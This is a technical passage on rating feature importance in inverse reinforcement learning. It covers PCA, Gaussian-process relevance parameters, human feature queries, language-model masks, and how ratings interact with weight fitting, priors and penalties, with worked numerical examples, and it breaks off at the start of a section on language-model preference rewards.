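PCA comes with a ready-made rating, each component's share of the total variance, but this share takes no account of the weight.

The table of four careful and four crashing drivers shows how far off it can be. Because the components are uncorrelated, the variance of the reward is the sum of wⱼ²λⱼ, where wⱼ is the weight on component j and λⱼ is its eigenvalue. With the true weights of 1 on left-lane time, 1 on the gap and −10 on collisions, the three components contribute 2 × 2.25 = 4.5, 100 × 1 = 100, and 0 to this variance.

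| Component | Share of variance | True weight | Share of the reward's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-lane time plus gap | 64% | 1.41 | 4% |
| Collisions | 29% | −10 | 96% |
| Left-lane time minus gap | 7% | 0 | 0% |

Collisions account for nearly all the differences in reward, but their importance rating is less than half that of the first component. Correcting the ratings would require the reward weights, which IRL has not fitted yet.

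### Strength of association

A rating can also measure how well a feature predicts some label attached to each run. For example, the F-statistic used for selecting features takes state density as the label. The ratings depend largely on which label is chosen.

Suppose the label for the same eight drivers is "careful" or "crashing". Collisions then predict the label perfectly, while the sum of left-lane time and gap gets no rating, even though it accounts for every difference in reward among the careful drivers. If the label were the true reward, the correlations would be −0.98 for collisions and 0.21 for the sum, which is the right order, but in practice the true reward is unknown.

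Ratings based on association are also high for features that merely accompany the important one. Bobu and colleagues describe a person who demonstrates keeping a cup away from a laptop and happens to hold the cup upright every time. The recordings cannot show which of the two the person cared about. In their own experiments on teaching features to a robot arm, spurious correlations made it difficult to train on positions and orientations together, so they used only one or the other.

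### Relevance parameters in Gaussian process IRL

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, fit the ratings and the reward together. Their method, GPIRL, is the single-layer Gaussian process that Jin and colleagues later extended. Its covariance function (or kernel) has the form already given for their model, except that each feature has its own parameter:

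k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σₖ Λₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ)²)

β sets the overall variance of the reward, and Λₖ ≥ 0 is the relevance parameter of feature k. Suppose two states are identical except that a police car is nearby in one (xₖ = 1) and not in the other (xₖ = 0). With Λₖ = 4, their rewards have a correlation of e⁻² ≈ 0.14, so they can differ widely. With Λₖ = 0.01, the correlation is 0.995. With Λₖ = 0, it is exactly 1, so the two states must have the same reward and the feature has no effect on it.

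GPIRL chooses the parameters together with the rewards u at a set of representative states. Apart from a constant, it maximises

log P(actions | reward) − ½uᵀK⁻¹u − ½log|K| + log P(β, Λ)

where K holds the covariances between the representative states. The first term is the maximum-entropy probability of the expert's actions. The second penalises rewards that differ between states the kernel treats as similar. The third favours kernels that treat many states as similar. For two states with correlation c, for example, |K| = β²(1 − c²), which shrinks as c approaches 1. A relevance parameter therefore tends to stay small unless letting the reward vary with that feature makes the expert's actions noticeably more probable.

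The last term includes a penalty of Σ log(Λₖ + 1). Its slope is 1 at Λₖ = 0 but only 1/11 at Λₖ = 10, so it pushes small parameters towards zero and hardly affects large ones. Levine and colleagues also add a small amount of noise to the feature values and penalize states whose rewards become completely dependent on each other. Otherwise, the third term would grow without limit as all the parameters shrank to zero, and the best solution would be a reward of zero everywhere.

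The representative states include random states as well as those the expert visited. Like Jin and colleagues' method, GPIRL can therefore identify collisions as relevant even if the expert never crashes.

The main test used a grid of coloured objects like Choi and Kim's, where only colours 1 and 2 affect the reward. With sixteen or more demonstrations of eight steps each, GPIRL's rewards led to policies about as good as those from the true reward. The learned rewards also worked in new grids with the objects rearranged. Levine and colleagues then raised the number of colours to twelve, giving 24 distance features, only two of which matter, and GPIRL kept its accuracy. FIRL did consistently worse, as did maximum-entropy IRL, even with a penalty that favoured sparse weights.

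Another test used a highway with police cars, like the one in Jin and colleagues' experiments. With distances and speeds split into yes-or-no features, GPIRL was only slightly better than the other methods on the training road but much better on new roads. It also did better than they did when people gave the demonstrations. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards. They add that maximum-entropy IRL should do about as well as GPIRL when someone already has good linear features.

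These scores measure the reward, so they are only indirect evidence for the relevance parameters. Λₖ has two weaknesses as a rating. It depends on units, so recording the gap in tenths of a car length divides the gap's parameter by 100. It also measures how abruptly the reward changes rather than how much of the reward depends on the feature. A reward that rises steadily with the gap can have a small Λₖ, while a minor penalty that starts at a sharp threshold needs a large one.

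### Asking which feature mattered

People can say what they care about, which avoids some of this guesswork. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two simulated drives and asked which they preferred, and then which feature was most responsible for the preference. The reward had seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and a preference for the right lane. The probability of naming feature f is

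P(f) ∝ exp(b · θ_f · |Φ_f(A) − Φ_f(B)|)

where θ_f is the feature's weight, Φ_f(A) and Φ_f(B) are its totals over the two drives, and b measures how reliably the person answers.

An answer reflects each feature's weight multiplied by how much that feature differs between the two drives. Suppose lane-keeping has a weight of 3 and differs by 0.2, while speed has a weight of 1 and differs by 1. The products are 0.6 and 1, so with b = 2.5 a person choosing between the two features would name speed 73% of the time, although lane-keeping has three times the weight. Counting how often people name each feature would give misleading ratings. Basu and colleagues instead use the formula to update a probability distribution over the weights after every answer.

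A pilot with a few people suggested that they compared drives more consistently when they were also asked the feature question. When two drives differed by half a unit of reward, the fitted model predicted that people would pick the better one 94% of the time with feature questions and 69% without. This may be partly because the algorithm chose pairs that differed in only a few features.

In the main study, ten students answered twenty queries of each type. Basu and colleagues then used the two learned rewards to compute drives for ten new traffic situations, and the students preferred the drive from the reward learned with feature queries 74% of the time. But each feature query asked for two answers, so the two types were matched by number of queries but not by number of answers.

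Wrong answers to feature questions did limited harm in simulation. As simulated users answered more randomly, performance fell towards that of comparisons alone. This result does not cover a person who consistently blames the wrong feature. In one test, letting simulated users say "I don't know" raised the probability assigned to weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8. When the algorithm also tried to predict which questions each user would skip, that probability fell to 0.23, possibly because its rule for choosing questions worked badly with those predictions.

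### Treating silence as information

If someone explains a choice by mentioning two features, the others probably did not matter. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, use this to create extra training data by swapping each combination of the unmentioned features between the two options and keeping the person's choice. If there are six features and the options differ on all four that the person did not mention, one answer yields fifteen new comparisons. Their full method also asks which option is better on each feature separately.

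The main test used mushrooms with six features, such as colour, smell and texture. With simulated answers, the method needed fewer examples than comparisons alone, and its advantage was largest when only one feature affected the reward. It also beat comparisons alone on a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from people's written descriptions.

Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people, twelve for each type of question, and the rewards learned from their answers showed the same pattern. People who answered the feature-by-feature questions without writing descriptions reported significantly more frustration and took significantly longer than people who only compared mushrooms. People who also wrote descriptions did not, which is odd because they answered the feature-by-feature questions too. With twelve different people in each group, this is weak evidence that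 writing descriptions adds no time or frustration. The participants also worked from a reward function they were given, so the study does not show whether people can identify what matters in their own preferences.

People may not mention a feature that matters to them if it does not differ between the options, so an omission can be misleading. For example, few drivers comparing two trips without collisions would mention collisions. Peng and colleagues swap only values that occur in the pair, so here the swap replaces zero with zero and does no harm. They also describe a version, which they did not use, where an unmentioned feature can take any value. That version would create false examples in which the driver is indifferent to crashing.

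### Teaching one feature at a time

The methods of Basu and Peng require a list of features. Bobu and colleagues' method has the person teach the features first, using the feature traces described earlier, and then fits the weights from a few demonstrations.

1. The person gives about ten traces for one feature.
2. A neural network φ learns the order of the states in each trace. The model gives state s a higher score than state s′ with probability exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).
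3. An extra term gives all starting points similar scores, and likewise all end points. If a trace starts where the feature is only half present, the person can enter a percentage.
4. The program rescales the feature, and the person moves on to the next one.
5. Maximum-entropy IRL fits one weight per feature.

The rescaling in step 4 makes the weights comparable, so their absolute sizes can serve as importance ratings.

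Bobu and colleagues compared this feature method with a neural network that learned the reward from 27 raw position measurements. They tested three rewards. The first depended on the arm's height above the table, the second added its distance from a laptop, and the third added its distance from a person. The network got up to 10, 20 and 30 demonstrations for these rewards, respectively, while the feature method got up to ten traces per feature plus one, two and three demonstrations. Across 10,000 test positions, the feature method's rewards were closer to the true ones overall (p < 0.0001). Both methods produced equally good movements for the single-feature reward, but the feature method produced better movements for the rewards with two or three features.

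In another test, the robot already had two features and lacked one. The feature method's error fell with more traces, while the raw-state network did not improve with more demonstrations.

The quality of the features depends on how well people teach them. Twelve novices, all with a technical background, taught features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. When the robot lacked only one feature, a reward using the novice-taught feature was still better than the raw-state network's, even though that network learned from expert demonstrations on the physical robot. The less clear novice results mentioned earlier came from a harder test, in which the novices taught every feature.

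### Learning a feature and its weight from comparisons

In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) learn a reward from a person's choices between pairs of drives, without traces or a complete list of features. They write four features by hand (staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions), and a neural network learns a fifth. They limit the network's output to between −1 and 1 so that it is similar in size to the other features. Training adjusts the network and all five weights to predict the person's choices.

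Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs for training and validation, then a standard set of 75 for testing. Adding a fifth, learned feature to the original four improved test accuracy by between 2% and 21% for fourteen of them. The exception was the driver whose choices the original four already predicted best. The fifth feature also produced visible differences between people's optimal drives, which had looked the same for nearly everyone with the original four. Adding more learned features brought no significant improvement.

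However, the weights become harder to read as importance ratings, because the learned feature captured aspects of heading, speed and collision avoidance, which the original features also covered. For some drivers it favoured turning right, and a large weight on the original heading feature cancelled this out. Reading that weight as a rating would suggest that these drivers cared unusually strongly about heading, when part of the weight only corrected for the learned feature.

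### Masks from instructions

More recent work uses language models to turn ordinary instructions into ratings. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4o an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and a description of the robot's state. The model returns a mask, a list of two-valued importance ratings in which mⱼ = 1 for every state component that the instruction concerns and 0 for the rest.

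The reward is a neural network that takes the state s and the instruction as inputs. Training minimises the usual maximum-entropy loss plus a masking loss:

L = L_IRL + c · Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s with noise in component j) − r(s)|

averaged over the demonstrations, with c setting the strength of the second part. If the mask marks component j as irrelevant, any change in reward caused by noise in that component adds to the loss. The reward therefore becomes flat along that component, as it does in GPIRL when a relevance parameter reaches zero.

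In the experiments, a robot arm handed over a mug near a table, a laptop and a person. The state had 19 components. Each simulated preference marked each of five features as wanted, unwanted or irrelevant, giving 242 possible preferences. The score was how often the learned reward gave the better of two movements the higher value. The main baseline received the instruction as an input but used no mask, and a second baseline set the masked components to zero before they reached the network. According to Hwang and colleagues, Masked IRL outperformed earlier language-based methods by up to 15%. The baseline without a mask needed about 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match it.

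Masked IRL also includes a test with 1,200 demonstrations on a physical arm, covering 50 preferences. When the learned rewards were used to choose among recorded movements, the method lost 44.8% less true reward than the baseline without a mask, and 59.4% less with perfect masks. But two experts gave all the demonstrations, so the result does not show how the method works with ordinary users.

If a mask marks an irrelevant component as relevant, the masking loss does not apply to it, and the reward can still pick up a chance correlation. Marking a relevant component as irrelevant makes the training work against what the person wants. Setting masked components to zero makes this second error permanent, because the network never receives the information. That baseline did poorly with GPT-4o's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. The masking loss only penalizes use of the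 component, so demonstrations that clearly depend on it can still outweigh the mask.

The error rates depend on how clear the instruction is. Hwang and colleagues tested vague instructions such as "Stay away" or just "Table". They also had GPT-5 rewrite these after comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points.

| Instruction | Marked components that were relevant | Relevant components that were marked |
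|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then rewritten | 71% | 88% |

Rewriting the instructions removed many unnecessary components but did not reduce how often a relevant one was missed, which is the more harmful error. The rewritten instructions included a correct version 76.4% of the time. On new preferences, Masked IRL with rewritten instructions still scored 21.4% higher than the unmasked baseline with vague instructions. These error rates come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and may not hold for newer models.

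### Editing the feature list through corrections

A single instruction may not mention everything that matters, and a person may only notice the omission when the robot makes a mistake. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which changes the feature list after each typed correction. If someone types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", GPT-4o can add distance to the laptop as a feature and write the code that computes it. It can also generalise that feature to all electronic devices and mask features that now seem irrelevant, such as distance to a bowl. Maximum-entropy IRL then refits the weights from demonstrations.

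The table compares FLEX with a method that only adds features, a method that only masks features from a long initial list, and a single request to GPT-4o to rewrite the whole list. It shows the reward in seven grid navigation tasks, where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst.

| Edits the task needs | FLEX | Adding only | Masking only | Single request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
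| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The tasks were designed around FLEX's three edits, so methods that make only one kind of edit were bound to do poorly on some of them. The last column is more informative because the same language model could in principle make every edit in one go. Its results were erratic.

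In simulated tasks with a robot arm, FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept it over five stages with changing objects. The other methods got worse as corrections accumulated.

Twelve people, five of them with little or no experience of robots, then used FLEX and the two single-edit methods. They watched a simulated arm's movement beside the movement it should have made, and typed corrections. On seven-point scales, they rated FLEX significantly higher than both other methods for understanding their intent. It also scored higher than the adding-only method for task performance and for avoiding unintended consequences. Differences in ease of use were not significant. From these corrections and expert demonstrations on a physical arm, FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. But the researchers had set the preferences, as in the mushroom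 study.

A wrong edit in FLEX has a larger effect than a wrong mask in Masked IRL, because FLEX removes a masked feature from the reward entirely. Demonstrations cannot restore its weight, and it returns only if a later correction leads GPT-4o to add it again. This is most likely to cause trouble for unusual preferences, since FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, and the paper lists personal or counterintuitive preferences as a limitation. FLEX also ignores what a correction implies about how much a feature matters. "Stay even further away from the laptop" suggests a larger weight, but FLEX uses it only to decide which features belong on the list.

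### Rating a feature that has no name

Most of these questions only work if the person knows what the feature is. Basu and colleagues state this as a limitation of feature queries, and Peng and colleagues assume that the words in a description can be matched to the right features. A principal component has no such description. Even a familiar name may not be enough. Bobu and colleagues note that people might not know how to teach a feature as abstract as comfort.

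One workaround is to have people rate the raw measurements and calculate each component's rating from its coefficients. This fails in the highway example, where one component is left-lane time plus gap and the other is left-lane time minus gap. If a driver rates the two measurements as equally important, both components get the same rating, because their coefficients differ only in sign. But only the sum matters to a driver who wants both, and only the difference matters to one who likes the left lane and a short gap. Signed ratings of the right size would solve the problem, but providing them would amount to writing down the reward.

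Plots can help people name a learned feature. Katz and colleagues plotted one driver's learned feature for different positions of the other car. The feature was low close to that car and off the road, and highest just to the car's left, which they interpreted as a preference for keeping up with traffic. The plot was the same in front of the other car as behind it, because the network received only the distance between the two cars. After they added an input for whether the gap was opening or closing, the plot showed that this driver preferred to be in front. The name people give a feature can therefore depend on which inputs the designer chose and which plots were drawn.

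Bobu and colleagues showed the novices in their study three-dimensional plots of the features the novices had taught the robot, and most thought it had learned the right one. But they already knew what the feature was supposed to be, and checking a plot against a known feature is easier than working out what an unfamiliar plot represents.

A designer could also avoid names by showing two drives that differ along a single component and asking which is better and by how much. The consistent answers in Basu and colleagues' pilot suggest that people find such pairs easier to compare. However, a component usually mixes many measurements, so the two drives would differ in several visible ways. A person who reacts to just one of them, such as a lorry passing close by, would be rating that measurement rather than the whole component.

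## Putting the ratings into the reward function

Chen and colleagues built an importance rating for each abstract feature into the reward function and tested it in simulated driving. The road had five lanes, and the controlled car drove at a fixed speed, faster than all the other cars, so it could avoid them only by steering. According to *Modified reward function on abstract features in inverse reinforcement learning*, performance was almost 10.6% better on average with the ratings than without them.

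The abstract reports this result but does not give the reduction method, the source of the ratings or the formula that combines the ratings with the weights. The reduction method is probably PCA, because *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning techniques* (Shao and Er, 2012) cites the paper when recommending methods such as PCA for extracting features.

If the two versions were otherwise identical, the 10.6% figure measures the effect of the ratings. Testing the extraction as well would require a comparison with raw measurements or hand-listed features. The figure also does not show that the learned reward came closer to the true one, since a car can drive better for other reasons. The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the performance measure. If performance means total reward, a rise from 100 to 110.6 is a gain of 10.6%, but adding 900 to both totals would reduce the gain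 to about 1.1% without changing the car's behaviour.

### When the fit cancels the ratings

Write mᵢ for the rating of abstract feature i. The obvious way to include the ratings is to multiply each feature by its own:

R(s) = Σ wᵢmᵢφᵢ(s)

Behaviour depends on the weight wᵢ and the rating mᵢ only through their product uᵢ = wᵢmᵢ, the effective weight. If wᵢ can take any value, the fit can reach any effective weight by setting wᵢ = uᵢ/mᵢ. Suppose an effective weight of 0.6 on the gap to the car ahead best explains the demonstrations. The fitted w is then 0.6 if the rating is 1, and 6 if the rating is 0.1. The reward is the same in both cases, so positive ratings have no effect, whether they are right or wrong. The relevance parameters of a Gaussian process would absorb fixed ratings in much the same way.

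Feature matching leads to the same conclusion. With ratings, the condition that maximum-entropy IRL imposes on feature i becomes

mᵢμᵢ(π) = mᵢμᵢ(E)

and dividing both sides by mᵢ gives back the original condition. The distribution over paths therefore stays the same. A rating of 0.001 has the same effect as a rating of 1,000, but a rating of exactly zero removes the condition and the feature with it.

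Any real gain from ratings must therefore come from something other than the multiplication. The procedure may limit or penalise the weights, stop before the fit is complete, or give some features a rating of zero. The designer could also apply the ratings after the fit, when the weights can no longer adjust. Shao and Er mention a precedent for adjusting a learned reward afterwards, in which Abbeel and colleagues found that rewards learned by IRL were often unsafe for flying a helicopter and needed tuning by hand.

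Applying ratings after the fit counts importance twice, because the fitted weights already reflect it. In the earlier example with crashing drivers, the true weights were 1.41 on left-lane time plus gap and −10 on collisions, and these features accounted for 64% and 29% of the variance. Multiplying each weight by its feature's share gives 0.90 and −2.9. The collision penalty falls from about seven times the other weight to about three times, even though the original weights were correct.

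### Ratings in the margin procedure

Abbeel and Ng's margin procedure limits the weights to ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, so ratings can affect the weights it chooses. Suppose the expert's totals exceed those of the learner's first policy by 0.2 on one feature and 0.6 on another. Without ratings, the weights with the widest margin are proportional to these differences, so the second feature gets three times the weight of the first.

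Now suppose the ratings are 0.9 and 0.1.

1. Multiply each part of the gap by its rating, which gives (0.18, 0.06).
2. Choose fitted weights in this direction. At length 1 they are (0.949, 0.316).
3. Multiply the fitted weights by the ratings to get the effective weights, which are proportional to (0.162, 0.006).

The first feature now has 27 times the weight of the second. The ratings differ by a factor of 9, but they shift the ratio of the weights by a factor of 81 because each rating enters the calculation twice. A designer who wants a ninefold shift can use the square roots of the ratings.

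In terms of the effective weights, the limit ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 becomes

(u₁/0.9)² + (u₂/0.1)² ≤ 1

so a feature's rating is the largest effective weight it can have.

Suppose the second feature is in fact important. The best policy for the reward above might match the expert on the first feature but fall 0.6 short on the second. Multiplying by the rating shrinks that gap to 0.06. With a stopping threshold of 0.1, the procedure ends there, and the learner never learns to match the expert on the second feature. With a threshold of 0.01, it continues, and the next weights are (0, 1), which put all the weight on the underrated feature. A tight threshold can therefore compensate for a wrong rating, but it requires more iterations.

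The performance guarantee changes too. If the learner matches the rated features to within ε, its loss under the true effective weights u* is at most

ε · √(Σ(u*ᵢ/mᵢ)²)

With ratings of 0.9 and 0.1, this is 1.1ε if only the first feature matters and about 8ε if the true weights are (0.6, 0.8).

Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, argue that the margin procedure works only if someone knows the correct scale of each feature. Their example has two features with equal weights, and a learner that matches the expert on the second but falls short by ε on the first. If the true reward in fact uses these features multiplied by λ₁ and λ₂, the learner collects the following share of the expert's value:

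1 − (λ₁/λ₂) · ε/μ₂(E)

With ε = 0.1 and μ₂(E) = 1, the share is 90% when the scales are equal, zero when λ₁ is ten times λ₂, and negative when the ratio is larger. This is consistent with Abbeel and Ng's theorem, which assumes a bound on the true weights. But that bound depends on the units of the features, and a designer who does not know the true reward cannot check it.

### Experiments with transformed features

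Neu and Szepesvári tested this sensitivity on a 10-by-10 grid with five features. They multiplied the features by a random matrix, which rescales and mixes them but leaves the true reward within their span. In a separate test they added random noise, which can put the true reward outside that span.

They compared the margin procedure with three ways of adjusting reward weights to reproduce the expert's action probabilities. Plain gradient descent moves the weights down the slope of the error. RPROP adapts the step size for each weight. The natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the policy rather than the weights. The table gives the average squared difference between the learned and expert action probabilities, counting states the expert visits often more heavily, so lower values are better.

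| Features | Natural gradient | RPROP | Plain gradient | Margin procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0051 | 0.0130 | 0.0011 | 0.0473 |
| Transformed | 0.0000 | 0.0110 | 0.0256 | 0.0702 |
| With added noise | 0.0163 | 0.0197 | 0.1377 | 0.2473 |

Transforming the features raised the margin procedure's error by about half, but the standard deviation with the original features was 0.148, so these averages alone are weak evidence that the transformation did harm. The margin procedure already had the higher error before the transformation, so scale does not explain all of the difference between the procedures. Importance ratings would only rescale the features, whereas the random matrix also mixed them, so this test is harsher than one using wrong ratings would be.

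The natural gradient's results fit the theory. With very small steps, it follows the same sequence of policies however the weights are scaled, provided it starts from the same policy. If a designer multiplies the features by positive ratings and fits the weights this way, the ratings have no effect, even if the fit stops early.

Plain gradient methods behave differently. In maximum-entropy IRL, the gradient for wᵢ is the rating mᵢ times the gap in feature i. Converting the step into effective weights multiplies it by mᵢ again, so for a given gap, uᵢ changes in proportion to mᵢ². If the weights start at zero, the gap is (0.2, 0.6) and the ratings are (0.9, 0.1), the first step in the effective weights has the direction (0.162, 0.006), the same as in the margin example.

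Suppose that without ratings, each step would move an effective weight 10% of the remaining distance to its best value. With a rating of 0.9, each step covers 8.1% of the remaining distance, and with a rating of 0.1 it covers 0.1%. After 50 steps, the weight rated 0.9 has covered about 99% of its original distance and the weight rated 0.1 about 5%. After 5,000 steps, the weight rated 0.1 has also reached 99%. The ratings affect the result only if the designer stops early, and the number of steps determines how strongly.

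### Penalties and priors

A penalty on large weights makes the effect of the ratings explicit. Ridge regularisation subtracts λΣwᵢ² from the log-probability of the demonstrations, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Substituting wᵢ = uᵢ/mᵢ turns the penalty into

λ Σ (uᵢ/mᵢ)²

The same effective weight costs 100 times as much with a rating of 0.1 as with a rating of 1.

In Bayesian terms, this penalty corresponds to a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any demonstrations arrive. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes the standard calculation for a reward with known features. The probability of a set of weights is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of each kind of feedback given those weights. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum.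 Apart from a constant, the ridge penalty is the logarithm of a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation for feature i proportional to mᵢ.

Many IRL methods can be described as Bayesian inference. Qiao and Beling argue that IRL with finitely many states can be written as a convex quadratic program that finds the most probable reward. *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2015) proposes a Bayesian framework that includes most earlier IRL algorithms as special cases. A designer can therefore often add ratings by changing only the prior.

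The prior enters the calculation only once, so its influence shrinks as demonstrations are added. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, and one demonstration carries as much information about each weight as the prior does at a rating of 1. With n demonstrations, the fitted weight of a feature rated mᵢ is then n/(n + 1/mᵢ²) times the weight that the data alone would give.

| Demonstrations | Weight kept at rating 0.9 | Weight kept at rating 0.1 |
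|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 91% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 99% |

Ratings therefore matter most when demonstrations are scarce. They can also help most then, because a few runs give noisy estimates of the expert's feature totals, and matching those estimates exactly reproduces the noise. The calculation assumes that the program sums the log-probabilities of the demonstrations. If it averages them and keeps λ fixed, adding demonstrations reduces neither the strength of the penalty nor the damage from a wrong rating.

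With the lasso, which penalises absolute values instead of squares, a lower rating lets a feature match the expert less closely. The penalty is λΣ|uᵢ|/mᵢ, and if the program averages the log-probabilities, the best fit can leave a gap of up to λ/mᵢ in feature i. With λ = 0.05, a feature rated 0.9 must match the expert to within about 0.06, while one rated 0.1 can be off by up to 0.5. In the earlier example, the fit would only have to reduce the second gap from 0.6 to 0.5.

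Some effects of a rating persist no matter how many demonstrations there are. Suppose a car always drives at 25 metres per second, so a 50-metre gap always lasts two seconds. After rescaling, distance and time are the same feature in these demonstrations, which therefore determine only the sum of the two weights. With ratings of 0.9 for time and 0.1 for distance, the ridge penalty gives time 81 times the weight of distance, and the lasso gives time all the weight. How the weight is split makes no difference at 25 metres per second, but at half that speed a 50-metre gap lasts four seconds, and the two rewards can lead to different behaviour. The ratings are resolving reward ambiguity here, and more demonstrations at the same speed cannot show whether they resolve it correctly.

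With a prior centred on zero, a high rating only reduces the penalty on a large weight and does not itself make the weight nonzero. If neither the demonstrations nor the comparison policies contain information about collisions, the collision weight stays at zero even with the highest possible rating. A designer who already knows that collisions are bad should centre the prior for that feature on a negative number. This requires a sign and a size, which a non-negative rating does not supply.

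### What happens when ratings are wrong

The clearest measurements of the harm come from ordinary regression, where researchers can generate data with known coefficients. In *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, Skinner, Guo and Li (2026) simulated ratings like those a language model might give, from 1 for an unlikely feature to 5 for a likely one, with a quality between 0.5 (no better than guessing) and 1 (perfect). Their simulations had 1,000 features, of which only 20 mattered, and either 100 or 250 observations.

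One of the methods they tested, LLM-Lasso, gives feature j the penalty

λ · |βⱼ| / rⱼ^η

where βⱼ is the coefficient, rⱼ the rating and η the degree of trust in the ratings. Multiplying each feature by rⱼ^η and then running an ordinary lasso would give the same fit, so the results also apply to scaling. At η = 0 the ratings have no effect. At η = 10, the highest value allowed, a feature rated 1 pays almost ten million times the penalty of a feature rated 5.

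LLM-Lasso chooses η by cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data and checks its predictions on the rest. For ratings with a quality of 0.7 or less, the error in the coefficients was up to 1.64 times that of a lasso without ratings, even though cross-validation should have set η to zero when the ratings were useless. Skinner and colleagues attribute the larger error to the variability of cross-validation, which can lead the method to rely too heavily on the ratings.

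Their alternative uses the ratings to set the prior probability that each feature matters at all:

θⱼ = s · rⱼ^η / (average of r^η over all features)

where s is the expected share of relevant features. Suppose s is 2%, and 20 of the 1,000 features have a rating of 5 while the rest have a rating of 1. With η = 0, every feature has a 2% chance of inclusion. With η = 1, the chances are 9.3% for the highly rated features and 1.9% for the others. With η = 2, they are 34% and 1.4%. The method puts half of its prior probability on η = 0 and learns η together with the coefficients, so it can discard ratings that conflict with the data.

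With random ratings, this method's error stayed within 0.1 of the same model without ratings. Good ratings helped greatly. In one setting, ratings with a quality of 0.9 cut the error to about a quarter of the baseline's 29.78, but that baseline was very poor, since setting every coefficient to zero would have given an error of 20. These results come from regression with independent observations, and nobody has shown that the same figures hold for IRL, where changing the weights also changes the policy.

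Before using their ratings, designers could compare them with a first estimate of which features matter. Skinner and colleagues propose this check but caution that the estimate is unreliable when data are scarce, which is also when the ratings have the most influence.

The adaptive lasso uses first estimates of the coefficients as ratings. *Score-Based Methods for Selecting Direct Causes in Reweighted Distributions* (2026) explains that it runs an ordinary regression, then penalises each coefficient in a second regression by the inverse of its first estimate, raised to a chosen power. With a power of 1, first estimates of 0.5 and 0.02 give penalty factors of 2 and 50. An IRL version would fit the weights once without ratings, then use their absolute sizes as ratings in a second fit. Unlike a component's share of variance, this rating can be high for collisions even if the expert never crashes.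 But if the first fit wrongly gives a feature a weight near zero, the weight will almost certainly stay near zero in the second.

Repeating the fit on different subsets of the demonstrations may not expose a wrong rating, because fits that all use the same wrong rating can agree with one another and still be wrong. *A Stable Lasso* (2025) uses fixed penalty factors based on a ranking of the features. It expects this to make the selected features more consistent across subsamples, but warns that whether the selection also becomes more accurate depends critically on the quality of those factors. The method does limit the harm from ranking a feature too low. The penalty factor is zero for the top-ranked feature and rises towards 1 further down the ranking, so no feature gets more than the ordinary lasso penalty. Dividing the penalty by a rating, in contrast, can make it arbitrarily large when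 the rating is close to zero.

### Choosing between scaling, priors and masks

Scaling the features is the easiest option when the fitting program accepts a table of features but does not let the designer change its penalty. With a ridge penalty, it is equivalent to a prior whose width depends on the rating. However, the designer has to know how the program fits the weights, because the same ratings of 0.9 and 0.1 can shift the relative weights by a factor of 81 in a margin step and have no effect in a natural-gradient fit. Scaling is also a poor choice for the margin procedure unless the designer adjusts the stopping threshold to the new units.

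A prior is better when the ratings are plausible but uncertain, as ratings from people or a language model usually are. The designer can choose how much evidence is needed to override a rating, and can learn part of that from the data using a parameter like η. With several hundred demonstrations and features that vary independently, a moderate prior will make little difference, and a designer could reasonably leave the ratings out. The prior is worth keeping when features overlap, because the ratings then determine how the weight is divided among them.

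Masks, which use only the ratings 0 and 1, are appropriate when someone knows that a feature is irrelevant or that the reward must not use it. Unlike scaling or a prior with positive ratings, they also reduce the number of weights to fit. But fitting the weights cannot restore a feature that was removed by mistake, so the masking loss of Hwang and colleagues is safer when the mask may be wrong.

A neural network may also keep using a named feature after the designer masks it. Mehta and Losey learn rewards with a network that can take the raw state and any named features as inputs, because a robot will meet tasks whose features nobody programmed. If the designer masks the distance to the car ahead but leaves both cars' positions in the state, the network can compute the distance from them. An effective mask has to cover every input from which the network could reconstruct the feature, but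 the reward may depend on other information in some of those inputs.

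## Applying the method to preferences over language-model answers

Developers of language models usually collect preferences by showing a person two answers to the same prompt and asking them to pick one. A reward model, a neural network that scores answers, then learns to score the chosen answer higher. Designers can compress, rate and fit these comparisons much as they would demonstrations, and some of the work is easier. Each comparison includes the rejected answer, so it contains some of the contrast that expert driving lacks. The fit needs neither transition probabilities nor repeated reinforcement learning, because there are no later states to consider.

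The standard model of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If r is the reward of an answer,

P(first answer preferred) = σ(r(first) − r(second)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

A lead of one unit of reward gives a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of two units gives 88%.

### Decomposed Reward Models

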